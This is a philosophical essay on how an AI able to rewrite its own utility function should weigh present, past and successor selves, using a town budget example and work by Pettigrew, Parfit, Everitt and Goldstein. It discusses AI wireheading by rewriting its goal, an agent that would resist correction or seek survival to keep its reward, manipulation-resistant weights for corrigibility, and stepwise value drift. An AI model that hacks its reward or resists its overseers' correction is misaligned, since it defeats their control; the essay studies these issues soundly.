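Some philosophers think it can be perfectly reasonable to change one's desires to fit the world. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey (2019) notes that theories that base a person's good on their preferences seem to imply that changing what one wants is as prudent as getting what one already wants. He thinks this follows only if one interprets those theories and prudential reasons in disputable ways. In one of his examples, Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut, can either take the final tests or take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent.

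Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change Your Desires*, disagrees, because Faith would be equally well off either way. He suspects that the pill itself influences our judgement, as does the feeling that becoming an astronaut is a greater achievement. If thinking for a little longer would change her desires in the same way, the change no longer seems a mistake. He also describes Steven, who lives in a cold city and does not currently care which weather he gets or prefers. Steven can choose between two drugs that would cure his depression, one of which would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. Heathwood concludes that Steven should clearly take the first.

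Steven's case is convincing, but his present self has nothing at stake, while the present AI loses 0.207 by dropping clinics. Heathwood also asks what is good for the person choosing, whereas the AI's values concern a town's services. A successor that is easier to satisfy does not help people who need a clinic.

Even if Heathwood is right, his view does not favour unity. If becoming easier to satisfy is reasonable, the AI should prefer the contented successor to the libraries-only one, as long as the contented one still splits the budget. If it is not reasonable, the libraries-only successor's perfect score is a poor reason to create it.

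In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke considers a compromise that seems more favourable to merging values. It would satisfy existing preferences where possible and change them only where they are unrealistic or in conflict. In her example, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains and Ben wants one by the sea, but they can afford only one trip, so changing someone's preferences seems a good idea. The AI's values also conflict, but the compromise does not determine whether the AI should drop one or expect less of both. Zinke also doubts that preference satisfaction alone could justify putting existing preferences first. The justification would have to come from something like autonomy.

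### Excluding impermissible selves

Pettigrew suggests we might give no weight to a self whose values are impermissible, such as one that has come to value oppression. This would deal with the most disturbing cases, but he acknowledges that it doesn't address milder ones. For example, we also disapprove of people who "sell out" by exchanging their values for harmless ones that are easier to satisfy.

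Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* gives an example that fits this description. Paul, a struggling artist, scores his life at 0.8 on a zero-to-one scale. He scores life as a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3, but if he became that banker he would score it at 1. Banking comes out ahead only if the banker's score gets a weight above 0.714, so equal weights favour art. Both sets of values are permissible. Voorhoeve argues that someone who ranked possible values only by how easy they were to satisfy would not be committed to any cause or relationship.

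The libraries-only successor is more like the banker than like the admirer of oppression. Funding libraries and funding two services to a decent standard are both respectable goals, so excluding impermissible selves would not change how the two successors compare.

Forrester proposes a graded test, on which satisfying a desire adds more to well-being the more fitting the desire is, meaning the more its object deserves to be desired. Suppose the present AI's values are fully fitting, and the successor's satisfaction is multiplied by a number *f* between 0 and 1. At equal weights, dropping clinics is then worthwhile only if *f* is above 0.914, so even a small discount for ignoring the sick would make it not worthwhile. Forrester counts complacent desires as unfitting, so the contented successor's satisfaction would also be discounted, but if that successor splits the whole budget, *f* only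 has to be above 0.707.

### Counting achievement instead of satisfaction

Another fix is to give each self credit for what it brings about and none for approving of what already exists. Someone who left the desire machine and did nothing would gain no credit, and neither would a successor satisfied by an empty building site. Lowering the standard from 1 to 0.7 would not help either, because the services would be no better.

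This does not exclude bad selves. Keller (2004) argues in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals* that achieving a goal makes a person's life better in one respect, even if the goal is irrational or immoral. A self that made it a goal to enforce its society's oppression might achieve a great deal.

The repair's effect on unity depends on whether a self's achievements are averaged or added. If they are averaged across its goals, the contented successor falls back to 0.707 while the libraries-only successor still scores 1. Unity then does better than lower standards, and the break-even weight for dropping clinics is 0.414 again. But averaging seems the wrong way to measure achievement, since a student could raise their average mark by dropping their weakest subject without achieving anything more. Adding gives the same verdicts as the scale that counts up from nothing achieved. No weight favours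 dropping clinics, but the AI has a reason to take on extra goals.

Achievements might also differ in importance. *The Elements of Well-Being* endorses Thomas Hurka's view that extended and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones. That view gives little support to the libraries-only successor, whose project is narrower and no harder. The philosopher Douglas Portmore argues that achieving a goal contributes more to someone's welfare the more they have personally sacrificed for it, regardless of the effort involved. The present AI makes a sacrifice when it gives up clinics for libraries. The successor has given up nothing it wants, so its achievement would gain this extra value only if its predecessor's sacrifice counted as its own.

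Hurka's *The Well-Rounded Life* treats balance between different goods as valuable in itself, but concludes that most people should specialise moderately, partly because seeking balance can have practical drawbacks. The AI can divide its budget without these drawbacks, so this reason for specialising does not apply to it.

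## Which weights on present and future selves can be defended

On the zero-to-one scale, the AI should drop clinics only if the successor's weight, *w*, is above 0.414. Pettigrew leaves the weights largely to the chooser. He examines several rational constraints on them, rejects nearly all, and thinks the few he keeps are closer to moral requirements. He also describes considerations a chooser could reasonably use to set the weights. In the AI's case, some of these support a higher *w* and others a lower one.

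### Judging by one self alone

If only the present self counts, *w* is 0 and the AI keeps both values. Omohundro and Bostrom took this weighting for granted. Its rationale is that the present AI makes the choice, and it wants both services to have money. Pettigrew objects that people could then never give up a narrow outlook unless that outlook itself gave them a reason to.

If only the successor counts, *w* is 1 and dropping clinics wins by 1 to 0.707. Sometimes the later self clearly should decide. Pettigrew imagines liking lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream best on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to deliver a tub on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. His brother, who hated broccoli, once refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. This reasoning is absurd because the brother wants pleasant food throughout, and only the source of the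 pleasure would change. The AI has no such constant preference behind its two values. Pettigrew also asks what it would mean to value something if one would accept any change of values, however radical, that brought more of what one then wanted.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves how each way of judging affects an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step in the paper's model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the total, discounting later steps by a constant factor.

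A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. It does best by adopting a function that assigns 1 to everything, which, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives a total of 10, the highest possible. For example, a chess program might find a bug in its text interface and use it to replace its goal with an instruction to return 1 whatever happens. It would then have no reason to play well, and in the worst case its only aim would be to survive so that it keeps getting the perfect score.

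A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees that a later self with other goals would act on those goals. Everitt and colleagues proved that if this agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original function, at least in the situations it reaches. It might rewrite its code to run faster, but it will make no change that lowers its expected utility by that function. Hibbard had already shown that such an agent has at least one optimal plan without self-modification. The newer theorem covers all its optimal plans, so the result does not depend on how the agent chooses among equally good ones.

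They also describe an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present utility function but overlooks how self-modification would affect its later actions. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself. In the budget example, it would expect to keep splitting the money evenly after deleting its concern for clinics, so it could delete that concern by accident.

| Type of agent | Keeping both values | Dropping clinics | What the agent does |
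|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.707 | 0.5 | Keeps both |
| Ignorant | 0.707 | 0.707 | Either |
| Hedonistic | 0.707 | 1 | Drops clinics or adopts another fully satisfied goal |

The theorems do not show that the realistic agent is right, because Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function. They call the agent's success by this measure nearly tautological. They also note that the agent would resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal, and that it might turn itself into an agent that no longer learned if the designers meant its utility function to improve with learning.

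The result for hedonistic agents is a stronger objection to giving the successor all the weight. The libraries-only successor scores 1, but so does a successor that is satisfied if nothing is built, or one that is satisfied by any outcome. If there were even a 1 per cent chance that the libraries' money would not arrive, the successor satisfied by any outcome would score higher than the libraries-only one. This weighting therefore supports dropping clinics only because doing so makes the successor easier to satisfy, and a successor with no particular preference would be satisfied more reliably.

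### Equal weight for every period

A more moderate approach gives the present self and every later period equal weight. Pettigrew quotes Socrates, who compares our preference for pleasures that are near in time to the way objects look larger up close. If nearness in time is no better a reason for preferring something than apparent size, the AI should not favour its present self merely because it comes first.

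With *N* future periods, the successor's weight, *w*, is *N*/(*N* + 1). If there is one future period, *w* is 0.5 and dropping clinics scores 0.75. If there are nine, *w* is 0.9 and the score rises to 0.95. Weighting periods equally therefore favours dropping clinics whenever the successor lasts at least as long as the present period.

Weighting every period equally is a problem because the present self's share shrinks as the number of expected future periods grows. A system that expected 99 future periods would give its present values 1 per cent of the weight, which is hardly different from ignoring them. Even three future periods are enough to favour a successor that is satisfied if nothing is built, because they give that successor a weight of 0.75, and any weight above 0.707 favours it.

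Pettigrew's own objection is that equal weights can alienate people from their choices. He borrows this from Peter Railton's discussion of utilitarianism, the moral theory that counts everyone's good equally. A person may share few memories, beliefs or values with the self of fifty years from now, so giving that self equal weight would seem to impose a stranger's demands. A utilitarian can reply that morality requires people to look beyond their own point of view, but Pettigrew thinks decision theorists have no such reply. He concludes that rationality does not require equal weights, though he does not say that it forbids them.

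This objection is weaker for an AI that keeps complete records, because its self in fifty years could remember today perfectly. It would still apply to a successor with different values, but because of the difference in values rather than the distance in time.

### Discounting by time

Suppose instead that each period counts for a fixed fraction δ of the one before. The weights are proportional to 1, δ, δ² and so on. Over an endless future they add up to 1/(1 − δ), so the present self's share is 1 − δ and the successor's is δ. The AI should drop clinics if δ is above 0.414. If there is only one future period, the successor's share is δ/(1 + δ), and δ has to be above 0.707 for the AI to drop clinics.

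One reason for discounting is that the future may never arrive. Pettigrew thinks this explains only a little of how people discount. Someone who preferred one block of chocolate today to two next week, purely because they might die before then, would have to put that risk at 50 per cent. A system whose operators might retire it next month faces a more serious risk, but the rule's probabilities already include it. Lowering the successor's weight as well would count the same risk twice.

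Discounting by time also makes the answer depend on how long each self lasts. Suppose the AI discounts at a rate that leaves 40 per cent of the weight after a year. If each self lasts a year, *w* is 0.4 and the AI keeps both values. If each self lasts a month, *w* is the twelfth root of 0.4, or about 0.926, and the AI should drop clinics, even though its values and discount rate are the same. Software has no natural unit of time that corresponds to a self, so this is a serious problem for using a discount factor as the successor's weight.

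### Parfit's connectedness

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a better basis for caring less about the far future. Two selves are psychologically connected to the extent that they share things like memories, beliefs and character traits. Parfit held that this connection often matters more in ethics than whether the two selves belong to the same person. Just as someone may care more about a close friend than a stranger, they may care more about their self next week than their self in thirty years. The discount would depend on how much they have in common with the later self rather than on the date.

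If weights follow connection, the present self counts for 1 and a single future self, the successor, counts for its degree of connection, *c*. The successor's share of the total weight is then *c*/(1 + *c*), which exceeds 0.414 only when *c* is above 0.707.

With more than one future period, the way connections fade also matters. Arif Ahmed, a critic of Parfit's proposal, points out that some mental traces, such as the memory of scratching one's nose, disappear within minutes, while others, such as the memory of a close friend's news, may last for years. Connectedness therefore falls quickly at first and slowly afterwards, unlike a constant-rate discount.

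Suppose 70 per cent of the AI's connection to its future consists of traces of which a tenth survive each period, and the other 30 per cent of traces of which nine-tenths survive. After one period, the connection falls to 0.34. An AI that discounted at that rate for ever would give its successor a weight of 0.34 and keep both values. But the longer-lasting traces keep later selves connected, which raises the successor's total weight over an endless future to about 0.735 and favours dropping clinics.

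For people, a large change in values usually comes with years of forgetting, but an AI could delete one term from its utility function and change nothing else. Its successor would keep all its memories and beliefs, so by those measures *c* would be close to 1, *w* would be close to 0.5, and the AI should drop clinics. If it were instead considering building a replacement from scratch with the same libraries-only goal, there might be almost no connection, and it should refuse. Copying its records into the replacement would reverse that conclusion. But copying records does nothing for libraries or clinics, so it seems a poor reason to become willing to give up clinics. For this choice, a measure of connection would have to include values.

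### Closeness of values

Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman supports including past selves. In Pettigrew's version, a young socialist count expects to inherit a large estate and wants to give it to the peasants who farm it. He signs a document that will transfer the land, arranges that only his wife can cancel it, and asks her to promise never to do so, even if he begs her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it.

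Parfit thinks she should refuse. This is puzzling, since the person who receives a promise can normally release the other from it. Parfit argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, not the person she made the promise to, because his values differ too much from the younger man's.

Pettigrew uses the case to support his advice to give more weight to selves whose utilities are closer to the present self's. The only utilities that count are those for outcomes to which the chooser gives some probability. For example, a future self's unusual opinion of a world in which George Eliot is the British prime minister should not affect the choice of a job.

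This approach also limits the influence of future selves with extreme utilities. Under fixed weights, a future self could override the present one just by caring enough about its own plans. If its weight falls as its utilities become more extreme, caring more need not give it more influence.

He proposes no formula. In an illustrative one, the present self has a raw weight of 1, and the successor has a raw weight of 1 minus the difference between their scores for the change, *k* − *m*. Each self's share is its raw weight divided by the sum of the two. For the libraries-only successor, the raw weight is 0.5 and its share, *w*, is one third, so the AI keeps both values by 0.707 to 0.667.

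| Successor | Raw weight | *w* | Break-even weight | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with 0.7 of each, splits the whole budget | 0.707 | 0.414 | 0 | Yes |
| Cares only about libraries | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.414 | No |
| Cares only about parks | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | No |
| Satisfied if nothing is built | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | No |

The second row would stay the same however strong the enthusiasm for libraries. The successor's satisfaction adds *w*(*k* − *m*) to the present self's score. Under this formula, that addition never exceeds about 0.172, even without the limit of 1 on the successor's score, so it cannot make up for the 0.207 the present self loses by dropping clinics.

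This formula deals well with the worst cases of the Stoic objection, since it gives no weight to a successor that is content with an empty building site. But its result for clinics changes if the raw weight is instead 1 minus the square of the difference. The libraries-only successor then has a raw weight of 0.75 and a share of 0.429, which is just enough to favour dropping clinics. Squaring leaves the order of distances unchanged, so Pettigrew's case for measuring distance in a straight line does not determine which formula to use.

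The choice of relevant outcomes can matter just as much. Suppose the AI could also spend everything on clinics, a plan the present AI scores at 0.5 and the successor at 0. Adding this outcome to the comparison raises the squared straight-line distance between the selves from 0.25 to 0.5, which lowers the successor's share from 0.429 to one third. The AI then keeps both values, even though it would never have chosen the extra plan.

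Weighting selves by their closeness to the present one is also conservative, which was a problem with counting the present self alone. If training had given the AI a badly mistaken goal, a successor with the right goal would get little weight because its values would be so different. Discounting a successor for having different values may be reasonable, but an AI that suspected its own values were wrong would have reason to discount it less.

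### Whether past selves count

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to base decisions partly on what they wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees and gives the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a career in music. She gave up time with friends to practise, and also to study so that she could support herself if music paid badly. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and came to value physics. Now her years of work have led to two offers on the same day, one to join a band and one to study physics.

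Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own pursuits to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight, even though her grandmother will never know. Pettigrew thinks the same holds for Blandine and her earlier selves, who never changed their minds about music and still valued it when they went out of existence.

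He goes further and argues that a self that has justly benefited from the sacrifices of earlier selves has an obligation to give their preferences some weight. He calls this the Beneficiary Principle. The weight should grow with the size of the sacrifice, and the obligation is stronger if the later self accepted the benefit voluntarily. An action does not count as a sacrifice if the person expected something in return or acted in order to get it. Otherwise, people could create obligations for others by forcing favours on them.

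If the AI has always valued libraries and clinics equally, its past selves score every outcome as the present self does, so counting them lowers *w*. With equal weight for each period, dropping clinics is justified only if there are more than 0.707 times as many future periods as past and present ones combined. An AI with no past would need at least one future period, while one with nine past periods would need at least eight. An AI could therefore be right to drop clinics early in its life and wrong to do so later, even with the same values and prospects.

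Past selves could also support the change. If the AI originally cared only about libraries and later came to care about clinics, its early selves would score a libraries-only budget at 1. The AI should then drop clinics if the early selves and the successor together had more than 0.414 of the weight.

The Beneficiary Principle probably gives the AI's past selves less weight than it gives Blandine's. Suppose an earlier self saved money so that both services would have more later. When the present AI spends that money on the services, the earlier self gets a return by its own standards. Under Pettigrew's definition, saving the money is closer to an investment than to a sacrifice, and an agent that always pursued its own goals would rarely make sacrifices. The AI may still choose to give its past selves some weight, but the principle does not require it to.

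Designers have a reason to leave past selves out of the weighting. Goldstein notes that an AI that kept giving weight to its earlier utility functions would limit how far people could persuade it to change. He therefore gives those earlier functions no weight in his proposal for corrigible systems.

### Weights designed to prevent manipulation

One of Goldstein's repairs for reward hacking makes the successor's weight depend on how much it would gain. In his paperclip example, keeping the goal scores 1,000, and switching to staples scores 500 for the present self and *X* for the successor. The AI is indifferent if the present self's weight, λ, satisfies

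1,000 = 500λ + *X*(1 − λ), which gives λ = (*X* − 1,000)/(*X* − 500).

If each staple is worth 10, *X* is 5,000 and the present self needs eight-ninths of the weight. If each is worth 100, *X* is 50,000 and the present self needs about 99 per cent. Making the new goal more rewarding therefore gains the AI nothing, so it has no reason to manipulate anyone into doing that.

Goldstein takes the idea from Soares and colleagues, who tried to design a system that would be indifferent to whether people pressed its shutdown button. He extends his formula to cases where the agent is unsure which utility function it will have. In his two-state version, the probabilities cancel, so the uncertainty does not change the required weight.

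For the budget, these weights are 0.586 for the present AI and 0.414 for the successor. At these break-even weights, both options score 0.707, so the rule favours neither. A donation of a single coin could then determine whether the AI kept its concern for clinics. This may suit designers who want to control the choice, but it gives the AI no basis for judging whether the change is good.

The method also has the odd effect of giving more weight to a successor that would ruin both services than to one that would fund libraries, which is the reverse of weighting by closeness. To make the AI indifferent to becoming satisfied with an empty building site, the successor's weight would have to be 0.707. No weights can make the AI indifferent to a switch that both selves would score below 1,000.

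Goldstein's other repair is the effort penalty, which gives future selves no weight if reaching them takes too much effort. He suggests that the weight could fall gradually as effort rises, to avoid a sudden jump at the threshold. Suppose the successor gets half the weight when no effort is needed, and this share falls in proportion to effort until it reaches zero at some limit. Dropping clinics would then be worthwhile only if the effort required were less than about 17 per cent of that limit.

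An AI could evade the limit by searching for manipulations that stay just under it. Goldstein replies that searching takes effort too, so the penalty also discourages the search. But effort is at best an indirect guide to whether a change is good. If designers set how hard each change is, they are really deciding which changes the AI should make, and its weights are just the means of implementing that decision.

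### Wanting to be unified

The AI might also wish it had different values. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but would like to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail has the balance he admires, and he expects to become more like her if they spend time together. Similarly, an AI could value libraries and clinics equally while wishing it cared about only one of them.

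Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to deciding by such higher-order wants. In one version, each possible self's weight depends on how much the chooser now wants to be that self. If the AI's approval were split 60 to 40 in favour of the libraries-only self, *w* would be 0.6 and it should drop clinics. A 45 per cent share of its approval would be enough, so it would not have to prefer unity.

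This differs from valuing single-mindedness as one more outcome, which would justify dropping clinics only if single-mindedness were worth more than 0.207 to the AI. If the AI included its desire to be single-minded in its utility function and also used that desire to set the weights, it would count the desire twice.

Pettigrew thinks higher-order wants give the right answer for Giang but cannot settle such choices in general, because they can change along with other wants. An AI with two values might even wish it had only one, while its successor with one wished it had two, so that neither would want to stay as it was. Appealing to a third level of wants could raise the same problem.

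He also doubts that higher-order wants deserve priority. If Giang's wish to be less serious conflicts with his love of seriousness, he can restore coherence by becoming less serious or by giving up the wish. Likewise, an AI that values clinics but wishes it did not could stop valuing clinics or give up the wish, and the conflict alone does not favour either change.

How seriously to take the wish for unity may depend on the reason for it. An AI might want a single goal because it believes that rationality requires one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rational agent need not have preferences that fit one utility function. Even if that is wrong, the AI with the budget already has one utility function covering both its values. If its wish depends on believing that rationality requires a single goal, the wish gives it no reason to drop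 clinics. Giang's wish does not seem to rest on this kind of mistake, so he has more reason to follow it.

### Copies and versions

All these weightings assume that we can count selves, and Pettigrew leaves cases where their number varies for later work. If each running copy of an AI gets one share, two copies of the libraries-only successor get two-thirds of the weight against a single present AI. Three copies of the successor that wants nothing built would get three-quarters, which is enough to favour creating them. If ten copies of the present AI were about to be replaced by one libraries-only system, that system would get 1/11 of the weight, and the ten copies should refuse.

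Connectedness does not solve this problem, because every copy could have all the original's memories. An alternative is to give each distinct utility function one share, however many copies have it. The successor's weight is then 0.5 whether it runs once or a thousand times. This seems better when the AI controls the copying, because if each copy had its own share, the AI could justify almost any change that left its successors better satisfied than it is now by making enough of them.

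Pettigrew imagines a group in which only one member at a time can make decisions, perhaps because a kidnapper has arranged it that way. When a member's turn comes, they ought to take account of what the others want. The AI's successor has a similar claim to a share of the weight, because it cannot take part in a choice made before it exists. A copy that is already running and can make its own decisions has a weaker claim.

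Later versions of a model are harder to classify. A developer might train the next version from the current one, keeping much of what it had learned, or might start again and keep only the name. By Parfit's standard, the shared name should not matter. The developer might also release the new version regardless of what the current one chose, which affects what the new version has at stake.

### Successors that exist only if chosen

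Suppose the developer is going to run a version that cares only about parks, and the AI decides only whether that version will control the budget. If the AI keeps control, the new version will still exist and will score the even split at 0. Keeping control is then worth 0.707(1 − *w*) and handing it over is worth *w*, so the break-even weight is 0.414. If the parks-only version will exist only if the AI creates it, keeping control leaves no new version to score the even split at 0. Keeping control is then worth 0.707, and so the break-even weight is also 0.707. A successor therefore has a stronger claim if it will exist either way, because keeping control would disappoint it.

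For the libraries-only successor, the break-even weight is 0.414 in both cases. That successor and the present AI both score an even split at 0.707, so the successor's presence would not change the value of keeping both services.

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who would prefer to be unmarried if they married, and married if they did not. He asks what prudence, or concern for one's own good, recommends. In his view, what counts is how people feel about a life while leading it, not how they would have felt about a life they never led.

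This supports Pettigrew's decision to ignore the complaints of selves that never exist. It also separates which option a future self prefers from how much that self likes what it gets. *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007) discusses a variant in which the person will prefer being married whatever they do. If they marry, they will hate their life; if they stay single, they will love it, though they would love marriage even more. Bykvist thinks they should clearly stay single. Pettigrew judges a choice between two menus the same way. The first menu offers a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, followed by the sorbet. The second offers a pill that makes the diner hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream. Pettigrew thinks the diner should choose the first menu, even though either pill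 would make them prefer the ice cream.

So a successor's being glad to exist is not an argument for creating it. The parks-only successor would be extremely glad, since it scores its own budget at 1 and the even split at 0, but Pettigrew's rule compares its 1 with the 0.707 of the AI that would otherwise have continued.

Bykvist's standard seems to go further than Pettigrew's and favour dropping clinics outright. The libraries-only successor would score its situation at 1, and the unchanged AI would score its own at 0.707. The present AI's score of 0.5 would not count, because no self with those values would exist when the libraries received the money. The *Comments* agree that, in cases like Bykvist's, prudence recommends creating whichever self would have the higher well-being. But that advice concerns the chooser's own good, and an AI that wants a town to have clinics is not mainly concerned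 with its own well-being. Its successor's being better off gives it no obvious reason to give up on the clinics.

On another view, the successor's satisfaction gives the AI no reason to create it, because if the AI keeps both values, no libraries-only system ever exists to miss out on its perfect score. Someone could accept this and still think it would be wrong to create a successor that was bound to be frustrated. The choice would then depend on the present AI's scores, which favour keeping both values by 0.707 to 0.5.

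That view is hard to accept in Aneri's case, because her later satisfaction in the police would be her own. It is easier to accept when an AI builds a separate system to replace itself. An AI that edits one line of its own code and keeps all its memories is somewhere between the two, and its successor's claim is stronger the more closely its case resembles Aneri's.

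## Small steps, reversal and exploitation

An AI that can rewrite itself once can probably do so again, and each new version will choose using its new values and perhaps new weights on its present and future selves. So an AI might refuse to drop clinics in one step and still end up caring only about libraries, through a series of smaller changes that it approved one at a time.

### How small steps add up

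Suppose the AI can adjust the rate at which it trades its values, instead of deleting one of them. As before, an AI with rate *p* gives that share of its concern to libraries and the rest to clinics. On the zero-to-one scale, it scores its own best split of the budget at

f(*p*) = √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

This is 0.707 when *p* is 0.5 and rises towards 1 as the AI becomes more lopsided. If the successor has the rate *q*, it will choose the split that suits *q*, and the present AI will score that split at

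(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) / f(*q*).

The break-even formula then gives the weight that the successor needs for each change.

| Change of rate | Staying | Change, by present values | Change, by successor's values | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (dropping clinics) | 0.7071 | 0.5000 | 1.0000 | 0.414 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.7071 | 0.6934 | 0.7211 | 0.495 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7211 | 0.7091 | 0.7616 | 0.230 |
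| 0.6 to 0.61 | 0.7211 | 0.7210 | 0.7240 | 0.044 |

The last figure is so low because the present AI's split is already the best one by its own values, so small departures from it reduce that value very little. If the rate rises by a small amount δ, the present AI loses about δ²/(2f(*p*)³). This loss is second-order, so halving the step quarters it. The successor gains about δ(2*p* − 1)/f(*p*), which is first-order, so halving the step only halves the gain. As the steps get shorter, the loss shrinks faster than the gain and the break-even weight falls towards zero.

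Exact balance is an exception, because when *p* is 0.5 the first-order gain disappears and the remaining gain is about as large as the loss. The break-even weight for a very short step is then close to one half, more than the 0.414 needed to drop clinics outright. A slight imbalance changes this. An AI with a rate of 0.51 needs to give its successor only a quarter of the weight to justify moving to 0.52. It has no corresponding reason to move towards balance, because a more balanced successor would be less satisfied than the AI already is.

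These figures are a problem for Pettigrew's advice to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's own. In the illustrative formula, the successor's raw weight is 1 minus the difference between the two selves' scores. An AI at 0.51 would give a libraries-only successor 0.338 of the weight, less than the 0.403 needed, so it would refuse to drop clinics. But it would give a successor at 0.52 almost half the weight and accept that step. The version at 0.52 would accept the next step for the same reason, and after 49 steps the AI would care only about libraries.

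Measured by each version's own values, the losses from these steps would total about 0.005. But the version at 0.51 would score the final result at 0.51, a loss of 0.197. An AI at exactly 0.5 would stay there, because this formula rejects every move away from balance. The margin is narrow, since the step to 0.6 needs a weight of 0.495 and gets 0.493. A rounding error or a small bribe could be enough to start the AI moving away from balance.

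Designers who weight successors by closeness to prevent manipulation can expect a similar problem. Goldstein's *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* suggests giving very little weight to a successor that values each staple at about 10, and more to one that values each at about 1. This would give the AI less reason to seek the stronger goal. But if each new version measures closeness from its own values, 25 successive increases of 10 per cent would raise the value of a staple from 1 to more than 10.

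### What would stop the slide

The slide depends on the zero-to-one scale. If the concern for libraries stayed constant while the concern for clinics faded, and both selves counted value up from zero, the score for achieving nothing, each successor would score lower than the version before it, so no weighting of the two selves would favour even the first step.

It also depends on each version looking only one step ahead. In Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would make him a murderer, but would accept a million for a pill that made him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He might reasonably take five of these. But when he considers the sixth, he is already slightly less of a pacifist and is comfortable going a little further, and the same happens with each pill after that. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*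 applies the story to AI systems that improve themselves. It describes the mistake as failing to anticipate that changing a setting will make the next version more willing to change the same setting again.

Foresight would help the AI with the budget, but it would not keep it at 0.51. Suppose the AI knows how every later version will choose, and the versions in between last too briefly to matter. Under the closeness formula, a version at 0.56 would be willing to go all the way to libraries. A version at 0.55 would be just barely unwilling, so it would refuse to move to 0.56, knowing that the next version would go the rest of the way. Earlier versions could therefore move up to 0.55 and expect to stay there.

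Alexander's solution is a commitment: Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The line is somewhat arbitrary, and by the time he reaches it he will want to move it. An AI would also need a commitment that its later versions couldn't simply delete.

Another approach is to keep the original self as a fixed point of reference and measure every successor's distance from it. The formula would also have to give no weight to selves beyond some distance. Without that cutoff, even the libraries-only self would get about a third of the weight, and the last steps towards it need a weight of less than 1 per cent.

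Keeping the original self's utilities in the average works better. Suppose the original self, at 0.51, keeps half the weight in every later choice, while the current version and its successor get a quarter each. Moving in steps of 0.01, the AI would go no further than 0.52, because each later step takes the budget further from the split the original self wanted. If the original values were mistaken, this protection would also slow their correction.

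### Why the successor would not change back

If the AI did drop clinics, its successor might later have the chance to restore them. Both the successor and the restored AI would score an even split at 0.707, while staying the same would score 1. If only present and future selves count, no weighting of them favours going back.

Only past selves would gain. They score the libraries-only budget at 0.5, so if they have a share *v* of the weight, staying the same is worth 1 − 0.5*v*, which falls below 0.707 only when *v* is above 0.586.

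That figure and the break-even weight of 0.414 add up to 1, because both choices weigh the same two sets of values against each other. The AI drops clinics when its old values have less than 0.586 of the weight and restores them when they have more. It would therefore reverse its decision only if its old values gained weight after it had given them up. Any weighting that favours the present self would instead reduce their weight, because the present self now cares only about libraries.

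This makes a trial period much less useful than it sounds. The AI could not safely adopt the new goal for a month and plan to return to its old values if the change turned out badly, because its new self would be judging the result. A timer or an outside operator would have to restore the old values, whether or not the new self wanted this.

### Why later approval does not justify the change

The successor would approve of the decision that created it. Pettigrew examines the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". It sounds sensible when someone is choosing between going for a run and watching a film at home, but much worse in the case of Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that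 she will prefer having had them to having had any other.

Deborah would be just as glad if she waited, so her future gladness cannot show that she must conceive now. Pettigrew argues that it doesn't even show that conceiving now is permissible, because the reasoning ignores her strong present preference to wait. Her later self would be equally satisfied either way, so the choice depends on what she wants now. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman had looked for a difference between good and bad uses of this reasoning, but Pettigrew concludes that it is invalid in every case. Even in the case of the run, one would also need to know what the runner wants now and how satisfying an evening with the film would be.

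The reasoning also relies on the wrong comparison. As with the two dessert menus, what matters is how satisfied each later self would be with its outcome, not whether it would prefer that outcome to the alternative. A successor that wanted only a bridge would be glad the AI had created it, even if the budget covered only part of the bridge and it scored the result at 0.3. But the unchanged AI would have scored its own result at 0.707, so the rule would reject the change at any weight.

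The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call a choice self-frustrating if making it leads the chooser to think it was the worst option, and self-reinforcing if it leads the chooser to think it was the best. Cheragh's choice about whether to write her novel is self-frustrating, since she will regret whichever option she chooses. Pettigrew thinks that neither kind needs special treatment, because a person can choose correctly and still wish the world had gone differently, and the rule never uses a self's opinion of a world that its choice did not bring about.

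Both options are self-reinforcing for the AI, because the libraries-only successor would prefer its own budget to an even split, while the unchanged AI would prefer the even split. Each version on the slide from 0.51 to 1 would also approve of the step that produced it. The change guarantees this approval, so the approval is not evidence that the change was good.

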